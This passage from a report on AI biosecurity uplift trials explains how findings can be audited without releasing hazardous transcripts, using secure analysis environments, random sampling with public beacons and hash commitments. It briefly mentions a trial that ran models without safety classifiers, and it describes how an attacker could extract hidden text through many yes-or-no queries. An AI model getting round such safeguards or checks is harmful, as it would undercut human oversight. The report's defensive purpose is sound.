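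An uplift trial does not need to copy Microsoft's perpetual funding. If a steward costs $50,000 a year, funding the role forever from an endowment that earns 4% after inflation would take $1.25 million, about two-thirds of the cost of the whole Active Site trial. Three years of access would cost $150,000 and would fit a plan to destroy the transcripts three years after publication.

Declassification is less likely to help with trial records than with the Paraphrase data, because better screening software can make a redesigned protein easier to catch but cannot disable a laboratory method. A transcript may still become less hazardous, as RAND's cyber records did, once public models can give the same help. The steward could have experts compare a sample of the restricted answers with those from public models once a year, then move tasks whose answers no longer add anything to a lower tier.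 Those transcripts would still need an agreement and a deletion date, because the need to protect participants' privacy does not expire in the same way.

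## Checking findings without releasing the records

People can settle many doubts about a trial without taking a copy of its transcripts. A statistician who thinks the team used the wrong test needs only the scores. Someone who suspects that the coders misread the transcripts may need to read only a few dozen of them, and can do so on the team's machines.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | What the checker needs | Mistakes it can catch |
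|---|---|---|
| Rerun the statistics | A table of arms, scores and codes | A poor choice of test, missing participants, slips in arithmetic |
| Recode the transcripts | All the transcripts and the codebook | Vague codes, and coders or programs that misread the text |
| Audit a sample | A full list of transcripts, their codes, and a random sample of the originals | Frequent coding errors |
| Repeat the trial | The tasks, the marking scheme, the model and new participants | A result that came from chance or from an unusual group of people |

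Readers can sometimes rerun a trial's statistics from its published totals. Active Site originally planned to compare its arms with a z-test, a standard test for two percentages. Hong and colleagues decided that the z-test was unsuitable for so few successes, and switched to Fisher's exact test before learning who was in which arm. That made sense for the main result, which had nine successes in total. On the cell task, though, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without. If AI made no difference, the chance of a gap at least that large in AI's favour is 5.9% by Fisher's test and about 4.2% by the z-test. The original test would therefore have given a positive result at the usual 5% significance cutoff, but a weak one, because a trial that tests four tasks separately will get at least one such result by chance almost one time in five.

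Readers need more than totals to check the result of the virus task. After the sessions ended but before unblinding, Active Site cut the pass mark to a fifth of its original level because it had given participants only small amounts of DNA. To calculate the result under the original mark, readers need the participants' individual measurements, which are a column of numbers with no hazardous text.

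Recoding sessions is easy when the tasks are harmless, because the records can be published. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether AI agents help people rerun the code behind published research, using five participants and 20 papers. The researchers worried that people's expectations of AI would bias the results, so they recorded detailed logs of the work with and without AI and published them. Anyone who doubts the researchers' interpretation of a session can check its log. In a trial with hazardous tasks, only cleared people can check the logs.

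### Why a repeat cannot replace the old logs

Repeating a trial can show whether AI helps a new group of people, but not whether the first team interpreted its own evidence correctly. If the two trials get different results, the first trial's records may be the only way to tell whether the coders made a mistake or the model gave different answers.

The same model may also no longer be available. The table gives the dates when OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew, or plan to withdraw, models from their own APIs, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

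| Model | Trials that used it | Withdrawal date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | Active Site | July 14, 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Scale AI | February 19, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Active Site, Scale AI, Anthropic's 2025 planning trial | June 15, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Active Site, RAND's cyber trial | August 5, 2026 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | Possibly OpenAI and Gryphon, which did not specify the version | October 23, 2026 |
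| o4-mini | Active Site, Scale AI | October 23, 2026 |
| o3 | Active Site, Scale AI | Due December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Active Site, RAND's cyber trial | Due December 11, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's virology trial | Due January 22, 2027 |

Anthropic removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its standard API in the same month that Zhang and colleagues published their results. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. If it keeps to that date, every model that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied to the Active Site trial will have left their standard APIs within eleven months of the paper.

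Researchers can sometimes repeat a trial after the model has been withdrawn. Amazon and Google set their own withdrawal dates for some of the Claude models they host, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to withdrawn models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to make past models publicly available again. But researchers would need the company's help to repeat a trial, and perhaps its permission to run the model without safety classifiers, as Active Site did.

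Advance notice doesn't solve this either. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models, and OpenAI gives at least six months for most of its models. Active Site's sessions alone took 58 days, and the whole project took more than a year.

Repeating a trial would not reproduce the original conversations, even with the same model. Chatbots normally choose words with some randomness, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. Only the log records which answer a participant received. It also records which model wrote the answer, which matters when the available models change during a trial. Active Site's participants got access to GPT-5 in session 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 in session 35. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the data collection by Zhang and colleagues, and only 11% of participants used it.

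### What practitioners say about secrecy and repeats

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift trials or were running one in the summer of 2025. The team had approached 53 people. Only one of the 16 interviewed worked for an AI company. Two of the paper's ten authors also worked on the Active Site trial.

The experts thought that trial reports leave out too much. One said that model cards, which developers publish with new models, often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or drew up a plan. These details would be of little use to an attacker.

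The interviews covered 16 trials, and the teams did not expect to publish three of them, for proprietary or security reasons. Paskov and colleagues recommend that policymakers rely on several trials with consistent results. That is sensible, but it works less well if the most alarming trials stay private, because the published trials could then agree and still be misleading.

One expert suggested addressing security with advisory boards and different levels of detail for different readers. Another said researchers can negotiate the right to publish in their contracts. Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on bargaining power, and a research team that needs a developer's unreleased model has little.

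The experts doubted that anyone could repeat a trial exactly. One had noticed more and more refusals from what was supposedly the same model, and could no longer get the earlier version. Another pointed out that when a reviewer asks for results on a different model, researchers need a new group of participants. A third said that even the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to AI. Several saw the logs as a partial remedy, since they are detailed enough for someone to audit participants' behaviour after the trial. Paskov and colleagues also want developers to keep fixed versions of models available, through secure access if necessary.

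Their own study involved a similar compromise. Two people coded each interview, but the team did not calculate how often the two coders agreed. The team also deleted the recordings after transcribing and anonymising the interviews. Deleting them protected experts who might have lost work by speaking openly, but it means that no one can check the transcripts against what the experts said.

### Claims that rest on hidden evidence

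Secrecy makes it easy to doubt that the danger is real. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI and biological risk in 2024 and concluded that it did not support popular concerns. They described the studies as often speculative, or limited in methods and transparency. Their table of early studies lists both the sample size and the participants' expertise as "not specified" for Anthropic's test of Claude 3. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not make clear whether it was statistically significant.

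Peppin and colleagues are right that nobody should have to accept a claim of danger based on a trial they cannot examine. The same applies to claims of safety, which a developer selling a new model has more reason to make. Published trials that found no significant effect were too small to rule one out. Critics who have only the summaries also depend on what the trial teams chose to emphasise. For example, Peppin and colleagues list OpenAI's trial as finding no statistically significant uplift, although OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a simpler test would have given a significant result.

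Later trials have answered part of the criticism. Peppin and colleagues wanted research that went beyond looking up information, and Active Site tested people in a real laboratory. Peppin and colleagues also judged that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet alone. The large effect that Zhang and colleagues found weakens that judgment, at least for work on a computer. But the complaint about transparency still applies. Outsiders cannot read the text behind the 89.6% figure on safeguards, and Paskov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that published trials still often omit key methods for safety reasons.

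### OpenSAFELY: sending the code to the data

One way to let outsiders test such claims is to keep the records in place and run the outsiders' code on them. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patients' health records from the Bennett Institute at Oxford, works this way. It is a secure research environment, meaning a protected system in which outsiders can analyse data but cannot take the data out. An analysis goes through five steps:

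1. The researcher gets approval for her project.
2. She writes and tests her code on dummy data, which are randomly generated records that contain no real patients.
3. The platform runs the finished code on the real records.
4. She looks at the resulting tables and graphs inside the system and removes anything that could identify a patient.
5. Output checkers inspect what is left before it leaves the system.

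Neither the researcher nor the output checkers ever see a patient's record. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), most checks take under 30 minutes and most requests get an answer in less than a week. Its *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) describes a public web page that lists every job as it happens, who requested it and what it did. OpenSAFELY also publishes researchers' code by default, though a developer on the project told GOTOpia, a site for software developers, that researchers can keep their code private until they publish a paper.

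This system would work well for the statistics of an uplift trial. An outsider could run a different statistical test, leave out the people who dropped out early, or apply the old pass mark to the virus task. She could also analyze the logs without reading them, for example by running the refusal count to test the 89.6% figure. Only a small table of counts would leave the system.

Running an outsider's program on chats she can't read would work badly for judging what the chats mean. The RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023) record a concern that real patient data are messy and that researchers need to look at individual events to judge their quality. OpenSAFELY partly addresses this with curated lists of medical codes that a program can use to identify patients with a given condition, but no such codes exist for bad advice from a chatbot. The program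 would miss refusals with unusual wording, and the outsider couldn't read the chats to find what it missed. Dummy transcripts would not help much, because they would not contain real participants' misspellings and private nicknames.

She could submit a codebook instead and have a language model apply it inside the system. That would test whether a different codebook changes the result, but she couldn't tell whether the model had applied it correctly, so somebody with clearance has to read at least some of the text.

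The output checkers would have to look for hazardous methods as well as information that identifies people. Allowing only numbers to leave the system would help, but a patient attacker could still extract a passage by asking hundreds of yes-or-no questions about which words it contains. Limiting the number of questions would make this harder, and a public list of submitted jobs would make it easier to notice.

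Publishing all of the code run on the transcripts could be a mistake. If a program searches for a particular material, anyone who reads the code learns that the material is worth searching for, which is an attention hazard. The archive could publish who ran each program, when, and for what general purpose, and show the search terms only to cleared reviewers.

### What 60 transcripts can show

An audit fills the gap that OpenSAFELY's method leaves. A cleared reviewer reads a random sample of the original transcripts and compares them with the team's codes. Suppose she draws 60 and finds no errors. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for hazardous prompts, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the transcripts contain a coding error. The exact limit is the error rate *p* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05 and

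*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

The limit rises quickly if she does find errors.

| Transcripts read | Limit with no errors | Limit with one error | Limit with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Whether 5% is good enough depends on the finding. If up to 5% of the transcripts in each arm have the wrong code, each arm's percentage could be wrong by up to 5 points and the gap between the arms by up to 10. An error that large could erase a 6-point gap but not a 22-point one.

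The reviewer should also draw 60 transcripts from each arm. If she draws 60 in total, each arm contributes about 30, and finding no errors in an arm's sample only rules out an error rate above about 9.5% in that arm. Errors could still be common in the AI arm, where the chats are longer and harder to code. At 20 exchanges per transcript and a minute per exchange, reading 120 transcripts takes 40 hours.

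This arithmetic assumes that she notices every error. If she notices only 80% of them, the true limit after a clean sample of 60 is about 6.1%. Someone else can measure the share she notices by secretly putting wrong codes on a few extra transcripts and counting how many she catches. Finding no errors shows only that the coders followed the codebook, not that the codebook was sensible.

### Who draws the sample

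The trial team must not choose which transcripts are checked. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain errors, a random sample of 60 has less than a 0.2% chance of missing them all. A team that picks the sample can easily find 60 without errors, and may do so unintentionally by choosing transcripts that are complete, easy to follow and familiar.

Letting the team run a random draw is not much safer, because the team can draw again if it dislikes the result. If the true error rate is 5%, a random sample of 60 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. If the team draws 20 such samples, it has about a 60% chance of getting at least one without errors to show the reviewer.

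Active Site's method for assigning participants to arms would prevent this. Its statistician used the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public service that issues new random numbers at regular intervals, and the team preregistered the times it would use. For an audit, the team would first finalize its codes and publish a numbered list of transcripts, without their contents, along with the program that draws the sample. It would then name a future time, and the number the beacon issued at that time would determine the sample. Anyone could rerun the program to confirm the result.

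### How hashes reveal changes to files

The reviewer also has to know that the transcripts she reads are the ones participants produced, and a hash, or digital fingerprint, can help. An algorithm such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

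Before the first session, the team can publish hashes of the task list, marking scheme and codebook on a public site that records the date. The files stay secret. Years later, a cleared reviewer can hash the files she receives and compare the results with the published hashes. If they match, the team did not change the pass marks after seeing how participants did. OpenAI could have done this for the marking scheme it withheld.

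The transcripts do not exist yet at that point, so the team should hash them at the end of each session and publish the hashes the same day. In a trial like Active Site's, one file per person per session comes to about 2,850 files in the AI arm, and the list of their hashes would be less than 200 kilobytes.

The team should add a long random string to each file before hashing it, and keep that string secret. Otherwise someone could work out the contents of a short file, such as one that records only a pass or fail, by hashing every possibility and looking for a match.

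A hash shows only that a file has stayed the same since the team published the hash. If someone deleted an embarrassing exchange before then, the hash would match the edited version. Publishing quickly leaves less time for such edits, and the reviewer can compare the list of hashes with attendance records to see whether any files are missing. Comparing the files with the model provider's log is a better check, if the log still exists.

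Redacting a transcript changes its hash, so the reviewer needs the original as well as the redacted copy. The audit has to take place before the team destroys the originals, because nobody can match them to the published hashes after that. The reviewer's signed report, which lists the hash of every transcript she read, can stay public after the transcripts are gone.
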